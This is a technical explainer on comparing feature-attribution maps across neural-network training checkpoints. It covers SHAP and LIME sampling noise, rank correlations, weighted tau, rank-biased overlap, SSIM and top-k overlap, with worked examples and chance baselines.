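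**GradientSHAP** is integrated gradients with many baselines. Its basis is a method called expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), for which *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) gives this formula:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim B,\;t\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-z_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{t x+(1-t)z}\right]$$

The software draws a background example *z* and a point *t* on the path, and averages the results over many draws. Captum's *GradientShap* also adds random noise to the input. The completeness check still works, but the exact scores sum to the output minus the average output for the background (*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, 2026).

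GradientSHAP and KernelSHAP can disagree even without sampling error. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. GradientSHAP does the same if the baseline is its only background example. The Shapley values that KernelSHAP estimates are ½ each, because raising either input alone leaves the output at 0. Switching between the two algorithms partway through a training run would therefore look like a sudden change in the network.

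### How much LIME and KernelSHAP vary

The original LIME took about 10 minutes to explain one image from Google's Inception network. At that speed, 500 images at ten checkpoints would take almost 35 days. Hardware has improved since 2016, but it is still tempting to use fewer samples.

Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise", because it gives little weight to samples far from the input. Recent measurements are less reassuring. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared LIME and KernelSHAP maps of ten inputs with maps that the same method made from 1,024 samples. The overlap in this table is the share of the top fifth of features that the two maps have in common, for the set of results labelled Choice:

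| Samples | LIME, top-20% overlap | KernelSHAP, top-20% overlap | KernelSHAP, Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.592 | 0.632 | 0.668 |
| 256 | 0.730 | 0.797 | 0.794 |
| 512 | 0.774 | 0.840 | 0.842 |

LIME's 512-sample map had a Spearman correlation of 0.793 with its 1,024-sample map. Two separate 512-sample runs would probably agree less, because a second 512-sample map would have a larger error than the 1,024-sample map. If the errors are independent and their variance halves when the sample size doubles, KernelSHAP's correlation of 0.842 implies a correlation of roughly 0.80 between two 512-sample runs. Explanation drift of 0.2 could then appear without any change in the network.

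Other studies found less noise. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) counted how many of 435 feature pairs had an unstable order. KernelSHAP's own randomness made 11% of the pairs unstable with 50 background examples and 4% with 200, whereas differences between 20 separately trained networks made 87% unstable. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* reports that KernelSHAP's variance was 0.007 within a model and 0.145 across models. It reports zero variance for TreeSHAP, an exact algorithm for models made of decision trees.

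*The Attribution Impossibility* concludes that 50 background examples are enough to detect instability between models. This is reasonable for separately trained networks, but neighbouring checkpoints may differ far less, so 11% could be a large part of the measured drift.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran SHAP with five seeds on fixed models and found substantial instability even for some high-confidence predictions, so restricting the probe set to confident predictions does not solve the problem. A better remedy is paired sampling, in which KernelSHAP tests each set of features along with the set of all the others. This significantly reduces the variance, according to *shapr* (2025). Running each method twice on the same checkpoint measures the remaining noise, which gives a baseline for judging drift.

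### From raw scores to a map

The raw scores usually go through several more steps before anyone compares them. One is whether to keep the sign. In this invented example, a model scores a loan application, and every score changes sign between two epochs:

| Feature | Epoch 8 | Epoch 9 | Absolute value at both epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Debts | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Years in job | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

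Spearman's correlation is −1 between the signed maps, because the order of the scores is completely reversed, and 1 between the absolute maps. Replacing negative scores with zero, as Grad-CAM does, gives −0.87.

The total also falls from 0.4 to −0.4, so the decision might well change and a prediction filter might remove this case. Smaller reversals would pass the filter. For example, if the scores went from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, the total would stay positive and the absolute maps would still agree perfectly.

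Absolute values are useful for finding which features matter, whether their effect is positive or negative. Signed maps are needed when the direction matters, as when a loan applicant wants to know what counted against them. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, removed features from images and retrained the network. When they removed the highest signed scores first, features with large negative scores remained, and the network could still learn from them. Removing features by absolute size lowered accuracy more, to 6% below the result of random removal. They also show that a feature can raise a class's logit but lower its probability, if it raises the logits of other classes more. A sign change between two maps may therefore occur because one was computed from the logit and the other from the probability.

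Colour pictures raise the same issue, because integrated gradients gives each pixel separate scores for red, green and blue. If these are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, their sum is 0, but the sum of their absolute values is 1. Adding the signed scores first preserves completeness. DEEL-AI's software can also take the minimum, maximum or mean across the colours. The mean ranks pixels as the sum does, but the minimum and maximum generally do not.

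Normalising puts maps on a common scale, which matters when measuring a plain distance between them. Rank correlation doesn't need it, because multiplying a map by a positive number doesn't change its ranks. Dividing each map by its total absolute score hides any change in overall strength, so a map whose scores have all shrunk to a hundredth of their earlier values looks the same as before. Dividing by the signed total is worse, because a negative total reverses the ranking. Capping extreme scores, often done to make heatmaps easier to read, creates ties among the most important pixels.

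Finally, pooling replaces the pixels in each region with their average. This can greatly raise agreement when pixel scores are noisy. Suppose two checkpoints have the same true regional scores, with a variance of 1, and every pixel adds independent noise with a variance of 9. The Pearson correlation between the pixel maps is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Averaging over regions of 14×14 pixels divides the noise variance by 196 and raises the correlation to 0.96. Pooling helps if the question is about regions, but it hides any movement of attribution within a region.

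*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method based on pooled ranks. OSCAR computes Grad-CAM maps, enlarges them to image size and normalises them. It then averages the scores in each region, ranks the regions within each image, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. It compares these median-rank profiles across three models rather than across checkpoints. One of the three predicts a sensitive attribute such as sex. If the model under test ranks regions similarly to that one, it may be using the attribute as a shortcut.

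Achara and colleagues use grids of 8×8 and 16×16, which probably means 64 and 256 regions, since they use those numbers for superpixels. Both grids are finer than the 7×7 map that a ResNet-50 produces for their images, so pooling cannot add detail. This may be why their main correlation differed by at most 0.03 between the grids across two datasets and two networks. Pooling would have more effect on integrated gradients, which scores every pixel.

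For comparing checkpoints, the first half of OSCAR, which ranks regions within each image, is more useful than the second, which takes the median over images. Ranking regions in the same image at two checkpoints gives two lists that can be compared directly. The median can hide change, for instance when attention moves from left to right in half of the X-rays and from right to left in the others. The median also requires the images to line up with one another, which is unnecessary when comparing two maps of the same image.

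### Settings to freeze

| Method | Keep the same at every checkpoint | Record at every checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Explained layer; use of the ReLU; grid size or interpolation | Number of all-zero maps |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline; number and placement of steps | Completeness error; output for the baseline |
| LIME | Saved superpixels and masks; fill; distance and its width σ; penalty; number of superpixels kept | Variation between sets of masks |
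| KernelSHAP | Saved regions or columns, background examples and sampled sets; penalty | Variation between sets of samples |
| DeepSHAP | Background examples; software version | Gap between the sum of the scores and the output difference |
| GradientSHAP | Background examples; random draws; number of draws; noise level | The same gap, using the average background output |
| All methods | Class; logit or probability; sign; colour channels; normalising; pooling; the order of these steps | Inputs with missing or constant maps |

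## Comparing whole maps with rank correlation

With the settings frozen, two checkpoints give two lists of scores for the same features of the same input. Rank correlation is one way to compare the lists. It uses only the order of the scores, with rank 1 for the highest-scoring feature.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Suppose that a map has *n* features, and that feature *i* has rank *a*ᵢ at the first checkpoint and *b*ᵢ at the second. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation, known as Pearson's, between the two sets of ranks:

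$$\rho=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,\sum_i v_i^2}}\;=\;1-\frac{6\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are the feature's two ranks minus the average rank, (*n* + 1)/2. The form on the right is valid only if neither map has ties. Because it squares the rank differences, one feature that moves ten places lowers rho as much as 100 features that each move one place.

Kendall's tau counts pairs of features instead. A pair is concordant if the same feature ranks higher in both maps and discordant if the order flips. With *C* concordant and *D* discordant pairs,

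$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A tau of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs keep their order. Like rho, tau runs from −1 to 1. Both average exactly zero over all possible orders because every order has a mirror image with the opposite score, as Lombardo (2025) explains in *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients*. This makes zero a natural mark for "no relation", which some of the alternatives lack.

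Rho and tau usually give different numbers for the same maps. If the scores at two checkpoints follow a joint normal distribution with a Pearson correlation of 0.8, rho is about 0.79 and tau about 0.59. A study that reports a tau of 0.59 may therefore have found explanations just as stable as one that reports a rho of 0.79.

Tau is also slower to compute if the software goes through the pairs one by one, since 50,176 pixels make about 1.26 billion pairs. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, recommends an older algorithm by Knight that gets the same result by sorting.

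### Ties and constant maps

Tied scores are common in Grad-CAM maps because of the ReLU. For rho, the usual treatment is to give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, so two features that share third and fourth place both get 3.5. For tau, the usual choice is tau-b, which removes tied pairs from the denominator:

$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-T_A)(N-T_B)}}$$

Here *N* is the total number of pairs, and *T* is the number of tied pairs in the map identified by its subscript. For the maps (0.5, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.3, 0), rho is 0.5 and tau-b is 0.4. The short formula for rho would incorrectly give 0.55.

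A variant called tau-a keeps all *N* pairs in the denominator. Corsi and Urbano (2024) explain in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* that both tau-a and tau-b treat a tie as missing information about a true order. Tau-a is the average tau over every way of breaking the ties, and it suits a comparison with a reference ranking. Tau-b corrects for the lost information and suits a comparison of two rankings when neither is the reference.

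When an attribution map has tied cells, its tau-a with itself is below 1. If 24 of the 49 cells in a Grad-CAM map are zero, the tau-a of that map with itself is only 0.77, whereas tau-b is 1. The cells that the ReLU sets to zero do have a real order in the map before the ReLU, which is another reason to save that map.

Some code ranks features with a plain sorting function, which may break ties by position in the list. Features tied at zero in both maps then appear in the same order and count as agreement. Corsi and Urbano found this effect in search results, where breaking ties by document ID inflated the similarity scores.

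A constant map, such as an all-zero one from Grad-CAM, leaves rho, tau and Pearson's correlation undefined because all three formulas divide zero by zero. The software returns the same missing value whether both maps are all zero, and therefore identical, or only one is, in which case they are very different. Counting these two cases separately is better than replacing the missing values with 0 or 1.

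### What the order leaves out

Rho and tau don't change under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. Gradients can be much larger at one checkpoint than at another, but if this only multiplies every score in a map by the same factor, Pearson's correlation doesn't change either. Ranks have an advantage only when the rescaling is uneven, for example when high scores grow by a larger factor than low ones.

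That advantage becomes a drawback when uneven growth is the change of interest. Suppose four regions have scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at one checkpoint and 0.97, 0.02, 0.008 and 0.002 at a later one. The first region's share has risen from 40% to 97%, but rho and tau are both 1, so explanation drift is zero, whereas Pearson's correlation is 0.78. A rank correlation could miss much of a change like the one in Howard and colleagues' experiment, where the map gradually concentrated on the small primes.

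Rank correlation also doesn't account for where the features are. If six pixels in a row have scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the pattern shifts one pixel to the right with the last score moving to the front, rho between the original and shifted scores is −0.83. Such a shift would barely change rho for a smooth heatmap, but integrated gradients often vary sharply from one pixel to the next.

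Rank correlation also doesn't account for how far a highlighted area moves. If a 49-cell map has one positive cell and 48 zeros, rho is −0.02 whether the positive cell moves to the next square or to the opposite corner. Pearson's correlation has the same weakness. Pooling the pixels into regions first keeps most small shifts from lowering the score.

When the image moves, one can realign the maps before comparing them. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, computed Spearman's correlation between the maps of consecutive video frames. They compared these maps directly because the frames differed so little. For a larger zoom, they applied the same zoom to the original image's map before comparing it with the zoomed image's map. Between checkpoints the image stays the same, so there is no known movement to undo. Searching for the shift that gives the best match would remove real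 changes in attention along with the harmless ones.

Finally, every rank counts equally, though people mostly look at the top of the list. Lombardo ranked 1,382 films by average rating, then moved one film from one end of the list to the other. Rho was still 0.996 and tau 0.997. In a list of *n* items, such a move gives a rho of 1 − 6/(*n* + 1). If the most important cell of a 49-cell Grad-CAM map becomes the least important and the rest keep their order, rho is therefore 0.88, which most people would call high agreement.

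### Ranks or Pearson?

The long tail of unimportant features can also make agreement look too low. Here are the scores of five features at two checkpoints:

| Feature | Score in map A | Score in map B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.091 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.10 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.11 | 5 | 2 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20, so rho is 1 − 120/120, or 0. Four pairs of features are concordant and six are discordant, which gives a tau of −0.2. But no score has changed by more than 0.019, and Pearson's correlation between the scores is 0.998.

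Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, conclude from cases like this that Pearson's correlation is the better measure, arguing that the relative sizes of the scores matter more than their exact order. In their example, two methods explain why a classifier considers a seven-word film review positive. Both give "great" by far the highest score. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, in opposite orders, so tau is −0.43 while Pearson's correlation is 0.99.

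Jukić and colleagues then compared four methods on two text classifiers: a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. Each comparison was between two methods on the same trained network rather than between checkpoints, but near-ties can scramble the ranks in either case. On all four datasets, Pearson's correlation was higher than tau for every pair of methods except DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP on the recurrent network, where both were 1. They take the gap as a sign that near-ties had lowered tau.

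This evidence is weaker than it looks, because tau is normally lower than Pearson's correlation even without near-ties. For jointly normal scores with a Pearson correlation of *r*, tau is (2/π) arcsin *r*. The last column applies this formula to some of their results, which are averages over five training seeds:

| Network and dataset | Methods compared | Pearson | Kendall's tau | Tau expected for normal scores |
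|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, SUBJ (film snippets) | DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent, SST (review sentences) | GradientSHAP, integrated gradients | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent, TREC (questions) | DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Recurrent, IMDB (film reviews) | DeepLIFT, integrated gradients | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Recurrent, IMDB | GradientSHAP, integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
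| DistilBERT, IMDB | GradientSHAP, integrated gradients | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

In the SUBJ and SST rows, tau is about as high as expected. It falls furthest below expectation on IMDB, whose reviews are long and probably contain many words with scores near zero. So near-ties may well lower tau for long inputs, but much of the gap comes from the different scales of the two measures.

The choice between Pearson correlation and tau can still change a conclusion. Jukić and colleagues also trained the recurrent network with a penalty that pushes its internal representations of different words apart, and tested whether this made the methods agree more. On SUBJ, the average Pearson correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.70 while tau fell from 0.52 to 0.48. On IMDB, Pearson fell from 0.72 to 0.64 while tau rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

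The main objection to Pearson's correlation is that one dominant feature can hold it near 1 whatever the others do. In the five-feature example, the first feature supplies 80% of the sum in the numerator. Without that feature, Pearson's correlation between the remaining scores is −0.99. One could fairly reply that those four scores hardly changed, so here is a pair of maps in which they did:

- Map C: 0.60, 0.16, 0.12, 0.08, 0.04
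- Map D: 0.60, 0.04, 0.08, 0.12, 0.16

The second feature has lost three-quarters of its score and the fifth has quadrupled. The ranks are the same as before, so rho is still 0, but Pearson's correlation is still 0.92. A planted marker or a bright label in the corner of an X-ray could dominate a map and hide changes in the rest of it. Pearson's correlation is also more sensitive than Spearman's to a few extreme scores. Lombardo cites simulations in which it varied more from sample to sample when the data contained many extreme values, as pixel attributions often do.

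I think part of the dispute can be tested by rerunning the same method on the same checkpoint. If the small scores vary by 0.02 between runs, the new order in map B is meaningless, and 0.998 is the fairer number. If the scores are the same every time, the network really has changed, though only slightly. Reporting both rho and Pearson's correlation takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between them is a good reason to look at the maps.

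### Giving the top of the list more weight

A compromise is to keep the ranks but give changes near the top more weight. Vigna shows the need for this by comparing two ways of scoring the importance of about four million Wikipedia articles. One counts the links to an article, and the other, PageRank, also considers how important the linking articles are. The two top-20 lists share 18 articles, but tau between the full rankings is only 0.75. Articles with just one or two incoming links pull this figure down, since tau among them is 0.31.

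Tau can also be misleadingly high. Closeness and harmonic centrality, two of the other scores, both depend on how many links one must follow to reach an article. Tau between them is 0.92, although their top-20 lists share no articles.

Vigna's weighted tau gives each pair of features a weight *w* that depends on their ranks *r*:

$$\tau_w=\frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(x_i-x_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(y_i-y_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(x_i-x_j)^2\;\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{sgn}(y_i-y_j)^2}},\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{1}{r_i}+\frac{1}{r_j}$$

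Here *x* and *y* are the scores in the two maps, and sgn is 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. Vigna computes the measure with each map's ranks in turn and averages the two results. The formula adds the two weights because multiplying them would give a swap between the first and last features almost no weight. On the Wikipedia data, the weighted tau is 0.95 for link counts and PageRank and 0.28 for closeness and harmonic centrality, which fits the top-20 lists much better.

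The result depends on how quickly the weights fall. When Vigna used weights that fall with the square of the rank, the correlations between all the scores except closeness were close to 1, so the measure no longer distinguished them. Weights that fall logarithmically gave almost the same numbers as plain tau. A study that reports a "weighted rank correlation" therefore has to state the weights. It also has to give the formula, because *Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several competing versions of rho and tau.

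Some of these versions do not average zero for unrelated rankings. Lombardo compared the film ranking with a random one, using weights of one over the rank, and got −0.275 for weighted tau and −0.331 for weighted rho. These versions give a film a large weight if it is near the top of either list. In unrelated lists, a film at the top of one is usually much lower in the other, so the heavily weighted films tend to have very different ranks, which pulls the correlation below zero. Lombardo's correction brings the two results to 0.001 and 0.009. Vigna's version avoids the problem when there are no ties, because it takes the weights from one map at a time.

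Rank-biased overlap is a different kind of measure, which Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*. They designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and share only some items. Let *A* with subscript *d* be the share of the top *d* features that the two maps have in common. Then

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}A_d$$

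Top-k overlap uses one depth, whereas rank-biased overlap averages the overlap over all depths and gives the shallow ones more weight. The parameter *p*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights fall with depth. It is the probability that an imagined reader, starting at the top of the list, continues from each feature to the next. With *p* = 0.9, this reader looks at ten features on average.

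An attribution map has a finite number of features, so the sum stops at *n* and the weights no longer add up to 1. With five features and *p* = 0.9, two identical maps would score only 0.41. Kriebel (2024), in *On Rank-Biased Overlap with Finite and Conjoint Domains*, corrects this by replacing the factor 1 − *p* with (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*ⁿ), so that identical maps score 1. At *p* = 0.9, the correction hardly matters for 49 cells but matters for a table with a dozen columns.

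Even the corrected measure is hard to interpret without a baseline because, unlike a correlation, it does not average zero for random orders. Two maps of the same five features must share all of them by depth five, so a complete reversal still scores 0.36 at *p* = 0.9, and randomly ordered maps average 0.56. With 49 cells, random orders average 0.20. Ties also need to be handled, and Corsi and Urbano give three versions of rank-biased overlap for this, two of which follow the logic of tau-a and tau-b.

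This table shows the results of the measures on the two invented examples, using Kriebel's correction for rank-biased overlap. The last column gives the average result after randomly shuffling one map's scores.

| Measure | Maps A and B | Maps C and D | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Vigna's weighted tau | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
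| Rank-biased overlap, *p* = 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Pearson's correlation | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.999 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The top-weighted measures give more weight to the first feature keeping its rank, but they still cannot distinguish the near-ties in A and B from the fourfold changes in C and D, which requires a measure that uses the scores themselves.

### Cosine similarity and SSIM

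Cosine similarity is Pearson's correlation without the step of subtracting each map's average:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2\,\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity can be high even for unrelated maps when they have no negative scores, as with maps from Grad-CAM or any map of absolute values. For example, two unrelated maps whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. For signed maps that average zero, cosine similarity and Pearson's correlation are the same.

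SSIM, the structural similarity index, comes from research on image quality. It slides a small window over two images and compares the average, spread and pattern of the values inside it, so unlike rank correlation, it depends on which pixels are neighbours. Its formula includes small constants that prevent division by zero, and their size depends on the range of values set in the software. If that range is 1 and the raw scores are around 0.0001, the constants are much larger than the terms calculated from the scores, and any two maps get an SSIM close to 1. Normalising the maps first avoids this.

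In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues show how far these measures can diverge. They replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. For integrated gradients, rho between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. SSIM and rho between the absolute values still reflected a visible similarity, as the outline of the bird in the picture remained recognisable. Grad-CAM had one of the highest SSIM scores in this test, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that its maps do respond to the weights. A high SSIM between two checkpoints may therefore reflect the shape of the picture or the smoothness of the maps.

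They also compared real gradient maps with random noise. Averaged over 50 images, the rho and SSIM values were all within 0.001 of zero. This confirms that zero is the right baseline for noise, but measuring how far from zero two unrelated smooth maps can land by chance requires a different significance test.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use an unusual scale for rho, (rho + 1)/2, because they average it with SSIM and top-k overlap, which they treat as running from 0 to 1, and want all three to have equal influence. The conversion moves a rho of 0, which means no relation, to 0.5. Two unrelated maps with an SSIM and a top-k overlap near zero therefore still get a combined score of about 0.17. The conversion also halves every difference between two values of rho, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 becomes a fall from 0.9 to 0.7. Explanation drift measured as one minus the rescaled rho is likewise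 half the drift measured as one minus rho.

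## Comparing the most important features with top-k overlap

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanations at work. The data scientists typically checked the five to ten highest-scoring features for each prediction, and 21 of them called these the most critical information they rely on. Top-k overlap measures how many of these features remain in the top k from one checkpoint to another and ignores the rest.

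### Comparing two sets of features

Let *S*ₐ be the *k* highest-scoring features of map A, and *S*ᵦ those of map B. The top-k intersection is the number of features in both sets. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, report this count, while *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) divides it by *k*. An intersection of 400 at *k* = 1,000 is therefore an overlap of 0.4. The Jaccard index divides the same count by the number of features in either set:

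$$O_k=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{k},\qquad J_k=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A\cup S_B|}=\frac{O_k}{2-O_k}$$

The overlap fraction and the Jaccard index can each be calculated from the other. If *L* features leave the top *k*, then *L* others replace them, so the two sets share *k* − *L* features and contain *k* + *L* distinct features in total. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) uses this reasoning for rankings of training examples. With *k* = 10 and five replacements, the overlap is 0.5 but the Jaccard index is 0.33, so a reader has to know which one a study reports.

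Another approach is to keep every feature above a fixed value in each map. This gives two masks, whose intersection over union (IoU) has the same formula as the Jaccard index. Unlike top-k, a fixed cut-off lets the size of each set vary.

In the previous section's example, the scores of four regions went from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.97, 0.02, 0.008 and 0.002. Rank correlation is 1, and so is top-k overlap for every *k*. If the software keeps the regions that score at least 40% of the map's maximum, the first mask has three regions and the second has one, so the IoU is 0.33. The IoU is below 1 because the scores became more concentrated in the top region, which did not affect the other two measures.

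However, two masks that each cover two regions and share one also have an IoU of 0.33. In that case, the highlighted area moved but stayed the same size. Reporting the size of each mask distinguishes the two cases. It also shows the highest possible IoU. For example, if one mask covers 10% of an image and the other covers 20%, their IoU cannot exceed 0.5.

A cut-off set as a fraction of the maximum score depends on a single pixel. If the highest score doubles, so does the cut-off, and pixels whose scores have not changed can drop out of the mask. A percentile cut-off avoids this, but it is equivalent to top-k, because keeping everything above the 90th percentile fixes the mask at a tenth of the image.

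### When the top and the rest of the list disagree

Suppose a saliency map ranks ten features. One later checkpoint swaps the features at ranks 1 and 2 with those at ranks 3 and 4 and leaves the rest unchanged. Another keeps the top two and reverses the order of the other eight.

| Change | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks 1 and 2 swapped with 3 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0 |
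| Top two kept, other eight reversed | −0.02 | −0.24 | 1 |

In the swap, four features each move two places, so the squared rank differences add up to 16 and rho is 1 − 96/990, or about 0.90. Only four of the 45 pairs change order, but someone who reads only the top two features would get an entirely different explanation. In the reversal, the squared differences add up to 168 and 28 pairs change order, yet that reader would see the same two features as before.

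The measures can also give different results on real maps. For *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) trained networks with different random seeds on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. Pearson's correlation averaged 0.61 between two networks' gradient maps of the same picture, and was no lower between one network's maps of different pictures. For the same two comparisons, the overlap of the top five pixels was 0.26 and 0.00. The correlation probably reflected a layout common to all the maps, such as blank borders, so the top five pixels were more informative here.

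### Order and sign within the top features

A plain overlap is blind to order inside the set. If the top five features reverse their order, the most important becomes the fifth and the top-5 overlap is still 1. Of the data scientists in the interviews, 18 also paid attention to the order of the top features, and 19 to whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues therefore define four measures, each of which counts features and divides by *k*:

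- **Feature agreement** counts the features in both top-k sets, so it is the same as top-k overlap.
- **Rank agreement** counts those that also have exactly the same rank in both maps.
- **Sign agreement** counts those in both sets that have the same sign.
- **Signed rank agreement** counts those that have the same rank and the same sign.

Here is an invented loan application with *k* = 4. The ranks depend on the absolute values of the scores, as in Krishna and colleagues' paper.

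| Feature | Score, epoch 8 | Rank | Score, epoch 9 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.60 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Debts | −0.40 | 2 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Years in job | 0.30 | 3 | 0.15 | 4 |
| Age | −0.20 | 4 | −0.05 | 5 |
| Postcode | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 | 3 |

The two sets share salary, debts and years in job, which gives a feature agreement of 0.75. Salary and debts keep their ranks, so rank agreement is 0.5. Sign agreement is also 0.5, because salary and years in job keep their signs. Only salary keeps both its rank and its sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25.

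Studies differ in how they choose the top features. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar take the highest values rather than the largest absolute ones, which excludes features that count strongly against the prediction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats zero as a third sign, alongside positive and negative. This affects maps with fewer than *k* non-zero scores, which are common with Grad-CAM and with LIME when it keeps only a few superpixels.

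Rank agreement is a strict measure. If a new feature enters at the top and pushes the others down one place, the top-5 overlap is 0.8 but rank agreement is 0. *The Disagreement Problem* defines a less strict version in an appendix, weighted rank agreement, in which each shared feature contributes 1 minus the ratio of its change in rank to *k*. This version gives 0.64 in the example, which describes the change better.

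The same appendix restricts Spearman's rho to features in the top *k* of at least one map. Like some of the top-weighted correlations, this version averages below zero for unrelated maps. In the ten-feature swap, rho is 0.90 over all the features but −0.6 over the four features in either map's top two.

To compare particular features, Krishna and colleagues suggest pairwise rank agreement, the share of pairs of user-selected features that rank in the same order in both explanations. A lender who wants to know whether salary still outranks credit score needs to check only that pair.

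None of these measures compares the scores themselves. Of the 25 data scientists, 24 thought scores from different methods couldn't be compared, because methods such as LIME and SHAP measure different things. That objection is much weaker when every checkpoint is explained with the same method and settings, so there is less reason to discard the scores.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

If two maps rank *n* features in unrelated random orders, each of the top *k* features in map B has a probability of *k*/*n* of being in map A's top *k*. The maps therefore share *k*²/*n* top features on average, and dividing by *k* gives an expected overlap of *k*/*n*. The top five cells of two random 49-cell maps overlap by 0.10 on average, and the maps share three or more of these cells in about one comparison in 200.

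Rank agreement has a chance level of 1/*n* for any *k*, because each position holds the same feature in both maps with that probability. If signs are also random and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance level is *k*/(2*n*) for sign agreement and 1/(2*n*) for signed rank agreement.

These levels matter most for tables with few columns. Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods using *k* = 5 on COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants that has seven features. Random orders would have an average feature agreement of 5/7, or 0.71, and the score cannot fall below 0.6 because any two sets of five out of seven features share at least three. They count disagreement as non-trivial when feature agreement is below 0.75, but two random orders would have an 11 in 21 chance of scoring 0.8 or more on a single input. They use the same threshold for rank agreement, for which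 chance is only 0.14. A feature agreement of 0.75 is therefore almost no evidence that the maps are related, while even a rank agreement of 0.6 is strong evidence that they are.

For masks, suppose that each covers a fraction *p* of the image, independently of the other. They share *p*² of the image on average and together cover 2*p* − *p*², so

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p^2}{2p-p^2}=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

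| Share of the image in each mask | IoU by chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 |

If the masks have different sizes *p* and *q*, the formula becomes *pq*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*). IoU may therefore rise late in training only because the masks are growing. Large masks may also explain why InceptionV3 had the highest IoU but the lowest ordinary correlation in Elangovan and Ting's X-ray comparison.

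To compare overlaps with different values of *k* or *n*, one can rescale them so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

$$O_k^{*}=\frac{O_k-k/n}{1-k/n}$$

Rescaling for chance makes a large difference to some published results. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues altered inputs slightly to disturb the explanations of trained networks. An ordinary network kept 84.2% of its top eight features on a 16-column version of COMPAS, and another kept 66.5% of its top 50 on CIFAR-10 pictures with 1,024 pixels. The overlap expected by chance is 50% in the first test and about 5% in the second. The rescaled overlaps are 0.68 and 0.65, so most of the apparent difference disappears.

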